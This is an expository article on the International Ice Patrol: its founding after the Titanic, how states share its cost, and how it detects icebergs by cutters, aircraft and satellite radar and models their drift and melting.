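# The International Ice Patrol and how states share its cost

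## Icebergs on the North Atlantic routes and the first patrols

The International Ice Patrol looks for icebergs near the Grand Banks, a wide stretch of shallow sea off Newfoundland, and warns ships where the ice is. The United States Coast Guard runs the service, and a group of maritime states shares the cost, roughly in proportion to the shipping each has in those waters. The arrangement is based on a treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), whose first version dates from 1914. The loss of the passenger liner Titanic in 1912 led directly to the patrol. Ice had been sinking ships in the area long before that, and shipping companies had already worked out a partial solution.

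### Where the icebergs come from

The icebergs break off glaciers that reach the sea on the west coast of Greenland. Only about an eighth of each iceberg shows above the water. According to the International Ice Patrol's report on the 2025 season, they drift south through Baffin Bay, between Greenland and Arctic Canada, then through the Labrador Sea, and reach the Grand Banks after several years. On the last leg they follow the Labrador Current, which carries cold water south along the coasts of Labrador and Newfoundland.

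An iceberg season is usually measured by the number of icebergs that drift south of 48°N, close to the latitude of St. John's, because transatlantic ships are likely to meet them south of that line. Most arrive in spring. *2024 North Atlantic Iceberg Summary* (Denton, 2025) gives monthly averages for 1983 to 2024 of 121 in March, 191 in April, 209 in May and 115 in June, with almost none from October to January.

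The count varies so much that averages are a poor guide to any one year. In 2005 the International Ice Patrol counted 11 icebergs across the line. In 2014 there were more than 1,500, according to gCaptain's *International Ice Patrol Kicks Off Annual North Atlantic Season*. The International Ice Patrol reported 385 for 2023, Denton gives 22 for 2024, and there were 250 in 2025. *Tourism Department Looks Back on Stunning Iceberg Season* (Power, 2026) reports that Newfoundland and Labrador's tourism officials were delighted with the 2026 season, but icebergs within sight of the coast are weak evidence of how many reached the shipping lanes.

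Much of the yearly variation in iceberg numbers comes from sea ice, which is frozen seawater rather than glacier ice. Sea ice shelters the icebergs drifting within it from waves and warmer water that would destroy them in the open, and keeps them off the shallow coast, where they would run aground and melt. Years with a lot of sea ice therefore tend to have a lot of icebergs. The numbers may also vary with the North Atlantic Oscillation, a shifting balance between low air pressure over Greenland and the Labrador Sea and high pressure over the middle of the ocean. Neither link makes the next season predictable. After the quiet year of 2005, the Ice Patrol reviewed its records and concluded that one light season does not mean another will follow. The service therefore has to be ready, and funded, even in years when hardly any ice comes.

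Ships go near the icebergs because the shortest path on a globe from northern Europe to New York bends north. The US Navy's hydrographer, the officer in charge of its charts and sailing information, wrote in the Hydrographic Office's *Annual Report* (1913) that the shortest tracks lie within sight of the Newfoundland coast and cross the entire region of icebergs and fog. A ship that sails from Southampton to New York on a single compass bearing, a somewhat longer course called a rhumb line, still passes through the waters that the Ice Patrol watches. A captain can avoid the ice by going further south, but this makes the voyage longer.

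### Lanes and ice reports before 1912

The U.S. Coast Guard's *International Ice Patrol* reports that ice destroyed 14 vessels and seriously damaged 40 between 1882 and 1890, not counting whaling and fishing vessels, which suffered heavily. Figures for earlier losses are less reliable. The Coast Guard reports 70 deaths on the Lady of the Lake, which sank in 1833 on its way to Quebec, while Khan's legal history of the service, *The International Ice Patrol* (2017), reports about 265.

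The first organised defence was a system of lanes. Matthew Fontaine Maury, an American naval officer and a founder of oceanography, proposed it in 1855, a few months after the steamers Arctic and Vesta had collided in thick fog off Newfoundland with the loss of more than 300 lives. Maury wanted eastbound and westbound steamers on separate tracks, and had icebergs in mind as well as collisions. The companies took their time. Cunard adopted seasonal tracks in 1875. Five lines, Cunard and White Star among them, agreed on common lanes in 1891, and in November 1898 all the transatlantic steamship companies concerned accepted a modified version. (Khan has only five companies joining in 1898; the Hydrographic Office, much closer to the events, places the five in 1891.)

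Under the 1898 agreement, ships used a southern set of tracks from 15 January to 23 August and a northern set for the rest of the year. Those dates fit the iceberg season well. The eastbound and westbound lanes lay about 50 miles apart where ice and fog were worst. Fishermen and tramp steamers also benefited because they now knew where to expect the liners.

The scheme had two weaknesses. First, it was a private agreement, and nobody could make a company join. As late as 1960, Khan notes, it covered only 25 companies, and the owners of the Andrea Doria and the Stockholm, which collided off Nantucket in 1956, were not among them. Second, its lanes were fixed, so a ship could leave Europe on a clear track and find a few days later that icebergs had drifted across it.

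Ice reports were supposed to fill that gap. The Hydrographic Office gave its charts and bulletins to volunteer observers on ships around the world in return for reports of what they saw. It published the sightings in a daily memorandum and weekly bulletins, and broadcast the urgent ones by radio. In January 1912 it wrote to shipmasters asking them to report ice through the Navy's radio stations. The system depended on which ships happened to be passing, and on whether the news reached ships already at sea. In September 1912 the hydrographer still hoped the companies could be persuaded to radio ice warnings to their own vessels.

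On the night of 14 April 1912 the Titanic, on its first voyage, struck an iceberg at about 22 knots and sank within three hours. More than 1,500 of the 2,224 people aboard died. The ship was on the agreed southern track. Earlier that day it had relayed to the Hydrographic Office a message from the German liner Amerika about two large icebergs about 20 nautical miles from where the Titanic later sank. In *Report of a Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Attending the Foundering*, the British inquiry concluded that the ship had been going too fast (Mersey, 1912).

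### The patrols of 1912 and 1913

The companies first responded by shifting the lanes south within days of the sinking. They shifted them south again on 19 April, and again on 11 May after the Amerika passed a berg at 39°N. By then, westbound ships were crossing the danger area about four degrees of latitude south of their normal track. By late June the companies wanted the old tracks back. The Hydrographic Office thought it safe to move only part of the way back, and only if captains doubled their lookouts near the ice and dropped to half speed at night. The companies returned to the normal tracks anyway on 8 July, but had to move south again on 20 July.

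Khan estimates that a southern detour added only about two hours to the crossing for a ship as fast as the Titanic. The shipping lines were still reluctant to take it, because they had high fixed costs and competed hard for passengers. A patrol suited them much better, since it let them keep their routes for longer and the government paid for it.

The Hydrographic Office proposed a patrol on 15 May, and the Navy assigned two scout cruisers, Birmingham and Chester, to take turns. Birmingham sailed from Philadelphia on 19 May and took five days to reach the ice. Chester took over on 7 June, and Birmingham returned on 19 June. The crews took measurements and radioed the position of the ice to passing steamers. Fog covered the ships most of the time, and more than once the crews lost ice they had found. Birmingham's captain fired a 5-inch shell into a berg, which made a hole but had little other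 effect. He also concluded that a drop in air or water temperature was little use as a sign that ice was near, so the crews could find it only by sight.

Birmingham left its station on 6 July on the Navy Department's orders, two days before the companies returned to their normal tracks. The hydrographer recommended a patrol every ice season and suggested using reserve cruisers one at a time.

The Navy had no ships to spare for the patrol in 1913, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *International Ice Patrol History*, and the job passed to the Revenue Cutter Service, an armed maritime service under the US Treasury. Two years later, that service merged with the Life Saving Service to form the Coast Guard, as Johnson (2026) recounts in *Coast Guard's International Ice Patrol*. The Revenue Cutter Service sent two cutters, Seneca and Miami, which worked out of Halifax in Nova Scotia from April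 to July. Their orders were more exact than the cruisers' had been. The crews were to find the icebergs and ice fields nearest the lanes, fix the southern, eastern and western limits of the ice, and broadcast the results. An American newspaper item of the time, *Icebergs Peril of Navigation*, reported the captains' advice on their return, which was that ships in fog near icebergs should stop and wait for the fog to lift.

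In the same spring, Britain's Board of Trade, the government department responsible for merchant shipping, chartered Scotia, an old whaler that had carried a Scottish expedition to the Antarctic. While the cutters worked at the southern edge of the ice, next to the lanes, Scotia went north towards the source. The ship's hydrographer, Matthews (1914), described the task in *Hydrographical Observations in the Labrador Current in 1913* as measuring how much ice had collected in the Labrador Current north of the liner tracks, where it might become a danger later in the year. The aim was to forecast the ice early enough for the companies to decide whether to change their instructions to captains.

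The Board of Trade and the main North Atlantic steamship lines each paid half the cost of the Scotia expedition, an arrangement of more lasting interest than what the crew found. Sydney Buxton, the Board's president, set out the terms in the House of Commons on 13 March 1913 (Hansard, 1913). The companies fitted out the ship, and the Board gave the master sailing directions and controlled the three scientists aboard. Marconi supplied the radio equipment free, and the director of a Prussian observatory gave kites to lift weather instruments. By 7 May the expedition had cost about £6,725, according to Hansard for 3 June. That day a member of parliament asked whether the ship was unseaworthy, underpowered, short of coal space and unable to reach vessels on the southern track by radio. Buxton replied that the Scotia was perfectly seaworthy and had just spent more than five weeks at sea, and that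 its radio only needed to reach the stations on the Newfoundland and Labrador coast, which passed the reports on.

### Who should pay for a warning

By the summer of 1913, American taxpayers were paying for two cutters, while British taxpayers and a few British companies were paying for a whaler. Ships from many other countries also used the warnings. Some terms from economics and shipping law help explain why this arrangement was awkward.

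An ice warning is close to what economists call a public good, a service that one user can enjoy without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from those who do not pay. A radio message giving an iceberg's position is as useful to the tenth ship that hears it as to the first, whereas a passenger who takes a place in a lifeboat leaves one fewer for others.

The second half of the definition is excludability, meaning how easily a supplier can keep non-payers out. A canal company can do this by keeping the lock closed until a ship has paid the toll. In 1913, however, the patrol cutters had orders to give ice information "at any time to any ship with which the patrol vessel can communicate". They could in principle have sent their warnings in code to subscribers only, but non-subscribing liners full of passengers would then have steamed towards known ice without warning, a year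 after the Titanic sank. The patrol would also have lost some of its best informants. In *International Ice Observation and Ice Patrol Service*, Bassett, the Navy hydrographer of the early 1920s, describes ships in the danger zone as both supplying and receiving ice reports by radio.

When it is impractical to exclude people who don't pay for a shared service, some will become free riders, using it without contributing. A steamship line that gave nothing towards Scotia but changed course because of its reports was a free rider. Its managers could reason, without being cynical, that Scotia would sail whether or not they contributed, which was true until enough other lines reasoned the same way.

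The Scotia bargain shows that private companies would pay something. But it covered one ship for a few months, and it was between the British government and shipping lines that the Board of Trade already regulated. Britain had no such authority over German or French companies. On the high seas a ship is subject to the laws of its flag state, the country where it is registered, which may not be its owners' country. An American holding company controlled the line that owned the Titanic, but the ship was registered in Britain, so British rules set its minimum number of lifeboats. Getting every user of the patrol to contribute therefore required the cooperation of the flag states.

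The states still had to decide how much each should pay. Dividing the cost by number of ships would treat a small freighter like an ocean liner. The usual alternative is gross tonnage, which despite its name measures the enclosed space inside a ship, not its weight. At the time, one ton stood for 100 cubic feet. The Titanic measured 46,328 tons and the French liner La Lorraine 11,168, so the Titanic would count about four times as much in a shared bill.

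The American patrol changed hands after one season because the Navy needed its cruisers elsewhere, and Khan judges that the arrangements of 1912 and 1913 could only be provisional, chiefly because they cost so much. A patrol that depends each spring on which department has ships and money to spare may not run in a bad year. The governments that met in London in November 1913 to discuss safety at sea made the patrol one of their main subjects, and the treaty they signed on 20 January 1914 divided its cost among 13 powers. The treaty was not due to take effect until July 1915, but Britain did not want to wait through another ice season. On 31 January it asked the United States, on behalf of the others, to begin at once on the same terms.

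## Finding the icebergs

When the American patrol resumed in 1914, its crews still looked for ice from ships. The search has since moved to aircraft and then mostly to satellites, and each move has let fewer people cover more sea. But satellites are worst at finding small icebergs, and icebergs have often shrunk by the time they reach the shipping lanes. This weakness mattered most in 2025, when the Ice Patrol had no aircraft.

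### Cutters and passing ships

From a lookout post 20 metres above the water, the horizon is about 9 nautical miles away. In clear weather a sailor can see the top of a tall iceberg beyond it, but in thick fog hardly anything is visible. A cutter could therefore watch only one stretch of the ice edge at a time. It also needed a full crew and lost days on each trip to and from port. Its great advantage was that it could stay beside a dangerous iceberg and keep broadcasting the position. Johnson counts forty cutters that served on the patrol between 1913 and 1990, although aircraft did most of the searching after the Second World War.

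Reports from passing ships cost the Ice Patrol almost nothing, but they have become rare. The International Ice Patrol's report on the 2024 season lists fifteen ships that sent in sightings, eleven of which belonged to the Canadian coast guard or navy. The Ice Patrol made 8,139 iceberg entries in its database that year, counting repeat sightings, and only four came from ship reports, a category that excludes most Canadian government ships. The scarcity of reports may be a sign of success, since merchant ships that avoid the ice shown in the Ice Patrol's warnings have none to report.

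A few reports still matter a great deal. In both 2024 and 2025, the Ice Patrol recorded one iceberg outside its iceberg limit, the published line that should enclose all the known ice. The Canadian Coast Guard reported both icebergs. Reports of no ice can also help. In March 2024, an aircraft crew found no icebergs in the Strait of Belle Isle, between Newfoundland and Labrador, and a Canadian Coast Guard ship confirmed by radio that it had seen none in the previous 24 hours.

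### Searching from the air

The Coast Guard tried out the idea in 1931, when it sent Edward Smith, a former ice observer on the patrol, to photograph Arctic ice from the airship Graf Zeppelin. Flights from Argentia in Newfoundland began in 1946, Johnson writes, first with a converted B-24 bomber and a year later with a converted B-17. In 1963 the Coast Guard moved to the HC-130, a four-engined transport plane, and it uses a later model, the HC-130J, today. (The aircraft that the HC-130 replaced also dropped magnesium and thermite bombs on icebergs, with no more success than the Birmingham's gunners had in 1912.)

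Aircraft overcame the problem of distance, but bad weather still hindered searches. Observers searching by eye fly parallel tracks 10 nautical miles apart. They need reasonable visibility and few whitecaps, because a breaking wave looks much like a small piece of ice. Days with these conditions are uncommon off Newfoundland.

Radar let crews search through cloud and fog. The Ice Patrol dates its "modern reconnaissance era" from 1983, when it began using modern airborne radar. The first type was side-looking radar, with antennas along the aircraft that sent pulses to the left and right. The echoes built up a picture of a wide strip of sea as the plane flew. An iceberg and a fishing boat appeared as almost the same bright dot, so the crew often had to fly over and look. In the 1990s the Ice Patrol added a forward-looking radar, which could stay on one target long enough to form an image of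 it.

The current search radar scans 360 degrees around the aircraft. It can also form images of single targets using inverse synthetic aperture radar, which works out a target's shape from its rolling and pitching in the waves. A ship's hull and superstructure are recognisable in these images. This is especially useful for ships that do not transmit on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system most large vessels use to continuously broadcast their identity and position.

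With this radar working, crews can fly tracks 30 nautical miles apart and still expect to detect 95% of small icebergs, which the Ice Patrol defines as 15 to 60 metres long. The Ice Patrol uses the 95% figure to plan flights, and it is not a count of what crews found and missed in any one season. If the radar fails, as it did on two of the 18 patrols in 2024, the tracks have to be 10 miles apart again. The Ice Patrol puts the resulting loss of coverage at 40%, although reducing the spacing to a third should by itself cut coverage by two-thirds.

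Aircraft crews still find many icebergs by eye. In 2024, they recorded 70% of their icebergs by eye alone and 1% by radar alone, and used both or a long-range camera for the rest. These figures understate the radar's contribution because observers watch the water near the plane while the radar covers areas further away. Where the ice is dense, observers also have no time to match each sighting to a radar echo.

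The drawback of aircraft is that they spend few of their flight hours searching. A detachment usually lasts nine days, including one for rest and one for maintenance, and takes up to six Ice Patrol staff besides the aircrew. In 2024 the detachments flew 168.6 hours. They spent 72.5 of these flying between the United States and the forward bases, and 49.6 flying between the bases and the search area. That left about 46 hours, or a little over a quarter of the total, to look for ice. Weather grounded the crews on five of their 40 days away, including four at St. John's.

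### How satellite radar shows an iceberg

The Coast Guard first used satellite photographs to locate ice in 1966, in the Northwest Passage. Johnson reports that satellite images were nearly 75% accurate in 2011 when compared with on-scene observations, that the Ice Patrol adopted satellites as a secondary method in 2016, and that by 2022 they accounted for 90% of the ice it identified. The 90% figure is a share of the icebergs found, so it doesn't measure how many the satellites missed.

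Most of the images come from synthetic aperture radar. The satellite sends microwave pulses down at a slant. Smooth water reflects most of the energy away and appears dark. The rough faces of an iceberg, and the corner where its side meets the water, send some of the energy back, so the iceberg appears as a bright spot. The radar works through cloud and in darkness. An ordinary radar would need an antenna kilometres long to pick out something tens of metres long from several hundred kilometres up. Synthetic aperture radar gets the same effect by recording echoes at many points along the satellite's path and combining them in a computer.

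Small icebergs are harder to detect in rough seas because wind-driven waves also scatter energy back, which brightens the background. Wave crests, fishing gear, marine animals and patches of weather can also produce bright spots where there is no ice. In an image whose finest detail is 20 metres, a 15-metre iceberg fills less than one pixel. Sharper images exist, but each covers less sea.

Sea ice can hide icebergs too. In past years, some went unnoticed inside the sea ice, broke free and drifted beyond the published limit. The Ice Patrol now makes sure its iceberg limit encloses the edge of the sea ice.

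Each morning during the season, an analyst at the Ice Patrol's operations centre in Suitland, Maryland, chooses images from the previous 24 hours. South of 52°N, where the icebergs are smaller and there is more shipping, the analyst looks for sharp images. Further north, coarser images that cover a wider area are good enough to follow the large, slow icebergs that may later drift south. Software from C-CORE, a Canadian company in St. John's, then marks possible targets, sometimes hundreds in one image. The analyst checks each target's size, shape, brightness and position relative to the sea ice, and compares its location with the positions ships broadcast by AIS. A target that matches a ship's position is almost certainly that ship, while one with no match may be an iceberg or a vessel that is not transmitting.

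A false detection pushes the iceberg limit outwards and sends ships on a needless detour, but a missed iceberg may lie in the path of a ship whose captain believes the water is clear. When analysts cannot tell whether a target outside the limit is an iceberg, they therefore treat it as one until a later search settles the question.

Optical satellites, which take ordinary pictures in visible light, give much more certain identifications, but cloud makes many of the pictures useless.

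### A test of automatic detection

In 2018 the Ice Patrol began testing whether software could do the analyst's job and perhaps also replace the aircraft. The Department of Homeland Security managed the work, named it Project Titanic, and adapted a ship-detection program from the Naval Research Laboratory. To calibrate the program, a team set out in 2019 to put location tags on 140 icebergs by drone, including some only 15 metres long. The drones had difficulty landing on irregular ice, and the small icebergs rolled so much that tagging them was nearly impossible. Most of the icebergs the team tagged were flat-topped and more than 60 metres long.

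The first trial used 49 icebergs and eight vessels, and the program correctly detected 60% of them. The evaluators excluded false alarms from that result. The Ice Patrol then compared the program's output with its own observers' sightings from aircraft in 2023 and 2024, when most of the icebergs were under 60 metres. It reported that the program correctly detected these small icebergs only about 4% of the time. Other government agencies tried more satellites and other techniques but improved on this only slightly.

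The 4% figure is for a single ship-detection program, calibrated mostly on large icebergs and working without a human analyst, so it does not measure the same thing as the 95% that the Ice Patrol expects of its aircraft. The Ice Patrol has not published a comparable rate for its analysts, but it reports that they are less reliable than flights for icebergs under 20 metres. Its database is consistent with this. In 2024 and 2025 satellites contributed no growlers, which are pieces of floating ice smaller than an iceberg but heavy enough to damage a ship. Aircraft contributed 31 in 2024 and 17 in 2025, when all the flights were commercial.

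Automation has worked better around Greenland, where the Danish Meteorological Institute uses it to find thousands of icebergs. The institute sends the Ice Patrol an estimated iceberg limit for those waters twice a week. The Ice Patrol assigns this limit a lower confidence level than its own, and the ships that cross it are mostly run by specialists in ice navigation who accept the risk.

### The seasons of 2024 and 2025

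The Ice Patrol planned 12 aircraft detachments for 2024 and flew five. It lacked the money for all 12 and chose to drop one early in the season because the risk was low then. The Coast Guard diverted the aircraft from two more for migrant operations, and from another to deliver parts to a stranded cutter. The Ice Patrol cancelled the last three in June because so little ice had come.

The International Ice Patrol planned 11 detachments for 2025 and flew none. It gives no reason beyond a lack of available aircraft. Competition from other U.S. Coast Guard missions is a likely cause, given what happened the year before. The Coast Guard accepted its 18th C-130J in January 2025, but a new plane needs about a year of fitting out before it can search for icebergs.

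| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Icebergs that drifted south of 48°N | 22 | 250 |
| Aircraft detachments flown, of those planned | 5 of 12 | 0 of 11 |
| Flight hours used, of 500 allotted | 168.6 | 0 |
| Satellite images the Ice Patrol analysed | 616 | 1,104 |
| Satellites' share of new database entries | 85% | 93% |
| Satellites' share of limit-setting icebergs | 60% | 85% |
| Database entries deleted after flights found no ice | 245 | 7 |

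Limit-setting icebergs are the outermost ones, which determine where the iceberg limit is drawn. There are never more than seven or eight at a time, and they matter more than all the others. In 2024 the Ice Patrol's own aircraft supplied 8% of the iceberg entries in the database and commercial aircraft another 4%, but together they supplied 32% of the limit-setting icebergs. The report that gives these figures elsewhere puts the Ice Patrol's aircraft at 35% of the entries, which does not match its own counts. Satellites are good at counting large icebergs off Labrador, while aircraft do much more of their work near the limit, where ships pass.

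In 2025 the Ice Patrol most missed being able to confirm that an area had no icebergs (last row of the table). When a crew searches an area thoroughly and finds nothing, the Ice Patrol can delete icebergs from the database and pull the limit in. A nine-hour flight on 3 March 2024 found no icebergs and justified a large reduction. The April detachment's flights brought the limit in by 250 nautical miles. A radar image can rarely justify such a change, because an area that looks empty may still contain an iceberg too small to show up.

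In 2025 the Ice Patrol's analysts went through 79% more images than the year before. The satellites worked well in the north, where analysts could find large icebergs and follow them south. In the south there were too few sharp images to search for small icebergs or to confirm that a particular one had melted. The Ice Patrol therefore kept icebergs on its charts for longer and allowed a wider margin around them. On 2 May the iceberg limit reached 864 nautical miles east of St. John's and 414 miles south. In 2024 it had reached no further than 356 miles east and 317 miles south. Some of the expansion was due to there being far more ice in 2025, but the Ice Patrol concedes that the limit may have been further south and east than necessary.

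No ship struck an iceberg that year, but collisions are so rare that one season without any proves little. Only one iceberg was found outside the limit, the same number as in 2024. That is not very reassuring, because fewer people were looking. The commander, Erin Caldwell, concluded that the available satellites could not fully replace aircraft and that the service would need aircraft for several more years.

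### Canadian flights and other countries' satellites

The Ice Patrol monitors icebergs with the Canadian Ice Service, the government office that charts ice in Canadian waters. The two take turns producing a joint warning. The Ice Patrol produces it while icebergs threaten the transatlantic shipping lanes, which in 2025 was from 30 January to 3 September. The Canadian Ice Service takes over for the rest of the year, when the danger is mainly to Canada's own ships and coast.

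During its quieter months the Ice Patrol surveys the ice that may come south. Over the nine surveys since 2017, the results correlate weakly with the number of icebergs that later crossed 48°N, though two consecutive surveys appear to fit. In December 2023 the Ice Patrol found 183 icebergs between 55°N and 70°N, 34% of them in sea ice, and 22 icebergs later crossed 48°N. A year later it found 295, 77% of them in sea ice, and 250 later crossed.

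Canada also pays for some flights. The Canadian Ice Service hired PAL Aerospace, a private company, for seven flights in 2024 and 28 in 2025, and the Ice Patrol planned ten of PAL's flights in 2025. But most of PAL's help is a by-product of other work. Of its flights that reported icebergs in 2025, 91% had some other main purpose, and oil and gas companies worried about their offshore rigs paid for 7%. These flights add icebergs to the database, but they seldom cover an area fully enough for the Ice Patrol to delete any.

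The satellites also belong to others. The European Space Agency publishes images from its Sentinel satellites in near real time for anyone to use, which makes them a public good much like the ice warning itself. The Canadian Ice Service passes on images from Canada's RADARSAT Constellation Mission, a group of radar satellites, and in 2025 these images became the Ice Patrol's main source. C-CORE, which watches for icebergs for oil and gas clients, supplied 41% of the database's iceberg entries in 2024, almost as many as the Ice Patrol's own analysts found in satellite images.

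Using other organizations' satellites saves the Ice Patrol a great deal of money but leaves it exposed to their decisions and to equipment failures. When the European satellite Sentinel-1B failed in December 2021, Sentinel radar coverage of the patrol's waters fell by half, and the replacement did not launch until December 2024. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for satellite intelligence, arranged access to two more sources. Canada's older RADARSAT-2 gives finer images, but the Ice Patrol has to order them up to 30 days ahead, by which time an iceberg near the limit may have drifted far away or melted. Analysts found it hard to tell icebergs from sea ice in images from ICEYE, a commercial group of small radar satellites.

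For 2026 the Ice Patrol hoped to resume its own flights if the Coast Guard could spare aircraft. It also planned to work with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the US weather and ocean agency, and with Canadian partners on using crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In January Johnson still described the service as relying on aircraft and satellites together. As of September 2026, the latest annual report the Ice Patrol listed was for 2025, so its published reports do not yet show whether the flights resumed.

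## Turning sightings into a daily warning

A sighting starts to go out of date immediately because the iceberg keeps drifting and melting. Days or weeks may pass before anyone sees the same iceberg again, so the Ice Patrol uses one computer model to estimate where it has gone and another to estimate how much of it is left.

In 2021 a single iceberg determined the warning's furthest reach. The Ice Patrol found it in a satellite radar image on 4 February, about 50 nautical miles northeast of Fogo Island, off Newfoundland. It drifted east and then south with the Labrador Current, and on 24 February it became the only iceberg to cross 48°N that year. Three days later, the iceberg's forecast drift pushed the iceberg limit to its southernmost and easternmost points of the year, according to the International Ice Patrol's report on the season.

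### From report to database

Watch officers at the operations centre turn each report into a standard message that gives the time of the sighting and each iceberg's position, size and shape. In 2025 they processed 1,756 of these messages, including 1,182 from satellite images and 492 from aircraft.

The officer then decides whether a reported iceberg is new or one the Ice Patrol is already tracking. If it is new, the officer adds it to the database. If it matches a known iceberg, the officer updates that iceberg's position, which the Ice Patrol calls a re-sighting. Of the 7,563 entries the Ice Patrol made in 2025, 2,413 were for new icebergs and the rest were re-sightings.

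Matching sightings to known icebergs is difficult because icebergs change shape and often drift in groups. *Analysis of Current Operations of the International Ice Patrol* (Armacost, Jacob and colleagues, 1995) calls the process partly an "art" and describes the rules used in 1994. An officer could match a sighting to a known iceberg if the two positions were no farther apart than twice the estimated error, up to a limit of 60 nautical miles, and the sizes were no more than one category apart. The officer also considered whether the water was shallow enough for the iceberg to have run aground and whether currents in the area were erratic.

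If an officer mistakes a new iceberg for one already in the database, a real iceberg is left off the chart. The opposite mistake adds a phantom iceberg, which stays in the database until the model calculates that it has melted or a flight finds nothing there.

### Predicting the drift

The Ice Patrol's software predicts the position of every iceberg in the database for midnight and noon each day. The drift model is an application of Newton's second law, in which mass times acceleration equals the sum of the forces:

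m × du/dt = F(water) + F(air) + F(rotation) + F(slope) + F(waves)

Here u is the iceberg's velocity, and m is one and a half times the iceberg's mass, because a moving iceberg pushes water along with it.

Water drag usually matters most, since most of the iceberg is under water. It depends on the area facing the current and on the square of the difference in speed between the water and the ice. Currents vary with depth, so the model the Ice Patrol adopted in 1980 divides the underwater part into four layers. Air drag works the same way on the part above the surface.

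The Earth's rotation turns moving objects to the right in the northern hemisphere, an effect known as the Coriolis force. The slope term accounts for gravity, which pulls an iceberg down the slight slopes in the sea surface that accompany large, steady currents. Finally, waves push the iceberg as they strike it and bounce off. The 1980 model had no wave term, but a Canadian model described in *Preliminary Verification of an Operational Iceberg Drift Model* added one, and the joint American and Canadian model used today also has one.

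The physics is simpler than getting the inputs right. In one comparison from the early 1980s, the winds that the US Navy supplied for the model differed by an average of 48% from those measured aboard a Coast Guard ship, and they tended to be too strong. Because drag grows with the square of speed, a wind that is 48% too strong more than doubles the push on the iceberg. (The Navy later changed its wind model.)

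Currents were a bigger problem. The Ice Patrol started from long-term averages, although the real current can change speed and direction within hours. Each season it also dropped about ten satellite-tracked drifting buoys. A buoy's measurements replaced the average near its track for a week, and the model then returned to the average over the next two weeks. An iceberg's path also depends on its underwater shape, which observers seldom know. If a report gave no size or shape, the model assumed a medium iceberg without a flat top.

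The Ice Patrol draws an error circle around each predicted position to show the uncertainty. Under the 1994 rules, the circle had a radius of 5 nautical miles at the time of the sighting and grew by 5 miles a day until it reached 30 miles after five days. If a crew sights an iceberg at noon on 1 May and the model moves it south at half a knot, or 12 nautical miles a day, the predicted position at noon on 4 May is 36 miles south of the sighting, with a circle of 20 miles around it. By noon on 6 May it is 60 miles south, with a circle of 30 miles, so the iceberg could be anywhere from 30 to 90 miles south of where the crew saw it. The area of the circle has by then grown from about 80 square nautical miles to more than 2,800, and a new sighting would reduce it to about 80 again.

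In 1985 the Ice Patrol tested the model against the known tracks of four icebergs. The table compares the model's errors with the radius the rule would have allowed.

| Days of drift | Radius allowed (nautical miles) | Actual error (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 17.5 | 40 |
| 3.3 | 21.5 | 30 |
| 4 | 25 | 45 |
| 4 | 25 | no more than about 11 |

Three of the four icebergs were outside their circles. When the testers replaced the routine data with winds and currents measured on the spot, all four stayed within the error the Ice Patrol allowed, though three barely did. Four icebergs are a small sample, but the result suggests that poor data caused more of the error than the equations did.

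The rule also stopped the circle growing after five days, though there is little reason to think the real error stops growing then. In a 1980 test, one prediction was off by 50 to 80 miles during a 25-day drift. Measured on 17 iceberg tracks, the Canadian model's error grew by 12 kilometres a day, which would take it past 30 nautical miles in less than five days. In the early 1990s, Ice Patrol aircraft returned to the same area only every 12 to 14 days, so an iceberg could drift for a week or more while its circle was probably too small.

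*Accuracy Assessment of Iceberg Drift Models Over Short Time Scales* found that a partly statistical model beat a purely physical one over roughly the first 16 to 30 hours. Such a model would be more useful to an oil rig with an iceberg in view than to the Ice Patrol, which has to predict the positions of icebergs that nobody has seen for several days.

### Predicting the melting

Sunlight melts the top of an iceberg, warmer water melts the sides as it rises along them, and wind and currents bring more heat. Waves do the most damage, driving warmer water against the ice at the waterline until they cut a notch. The ice above the notch loses its support and eventually breaks off. This can unbalance the iceberg and make it roll, exposing a new side to the waves.

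The International Ice Patrol gives the formula for wave erosion, the dominant term in its deterioration model:

V = 0.000146 × (R/H)^0.2 × (H/τ) × ΔT

V is the rate of erosion in metres per second, R is the roughness of the ice (usually taken as 1 centimetre), H is the height of the waves in metres, τ is the time in seconds between waves, and ΔT is how much warmer the water is than the ice, in degrees Celsius. With waves 2 metres high arriving every 8 seconds in water 4 degrees warmer than the ice, the iceberg loses about 4.4 metres a day. At that rate, a 60-metre iceberg would last about two weeks. If the water were only 1 degree warmer, the loss would be 1.1 metres a day.

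The formula suggested why an area off western Greenland had almost no icebergs in 2020. Charts that the Ice Patrol sent to ships on an exercise showed the gap northwest of Nuuk, though there were thousands of icebergs to the north and south. A ship's captain asked whether the gap was real or due to the quality of the satellite images. Satellites and ships continued to find the area empty until the end of September. Don Rudnickas, an Ice Patrol officer, then calculated that an iceberg drifting at one knot from the Helheim glacier in eastern Greenland would take about 38 days to get there, but that waves in the conditions of 2020 would have destroyed a 200-metre iceberg by day 33. He used an idealised route and speed, so the day counts are rough, but waves are a plausible explanation for the gap.

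A daily rate of erosion cannot show when an iceberg will break up. In May 2019, a 135-metre iceberg carrying a location tag off Newfoundland split in half the morning after the waves around it had risen sharply. The model can indicate that such waves endanger an iceberg, but the timing of a break-up also depends on cracks and earlier erosion.

Venkatesh, El-Tahan and Mitten tested a similar model on two icebergs that had run aground outside St. John's harbour in June 1983. The model underestimated the loss of ice by about 10%. This error is small and on the safe side, because underestimating the loss keeps icebergs on the chart for longer. But these icebergs stayed in one place, so researchers could measure the waves and water temperature, which the Ice Patrol has to estimate for a drifting iceberg.

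Better estimates of sea conditions may not improve the melting forecast much. Armacost, in *Analysis of the IIP Iceberg Deterioration Model*, found that the first estimate of the iceberg's size affected the forecast more than anything else. Errors in predicted melting therefore come mostly from an observer or analyst misjudging the iceberg's length, while errors in predicted drift come mostly from poor data on winds and currents.

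### Taking an iceberg off the chart

The Ice Patrol can delete an iceberg if a search finds its error circle empty, if more than 30 days have passed since the last sighting, or if the model estimates that it has melted by a wide enough margin. In 1994, a radar search near the iceberg limit had to cover the area twice, with waves below 6 feet, before an officer could delete an iceberg. Farther inside the limit, one pass was enough. The commander also had to approve any deletion that would move the limit significantly.

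The model expresses melting as a percentage. At 100% there should be nothing left of the iceberg, but the scale continues to 500%, when the sea could have melted it five times over. The Ice Patrol normally deletes an iceberg at 125% if it is well inside the limit and at 150% if it is close to the limit. In 2025, when there were no Ice Patrol flights to check, the Ice Patrol waited for more than 200%. If an iceberg near the limit reaches 100% in ten days and conditions stay the same, it stays on the chart for 15 days under the normal rule and more than 20 under the 2025 rule.

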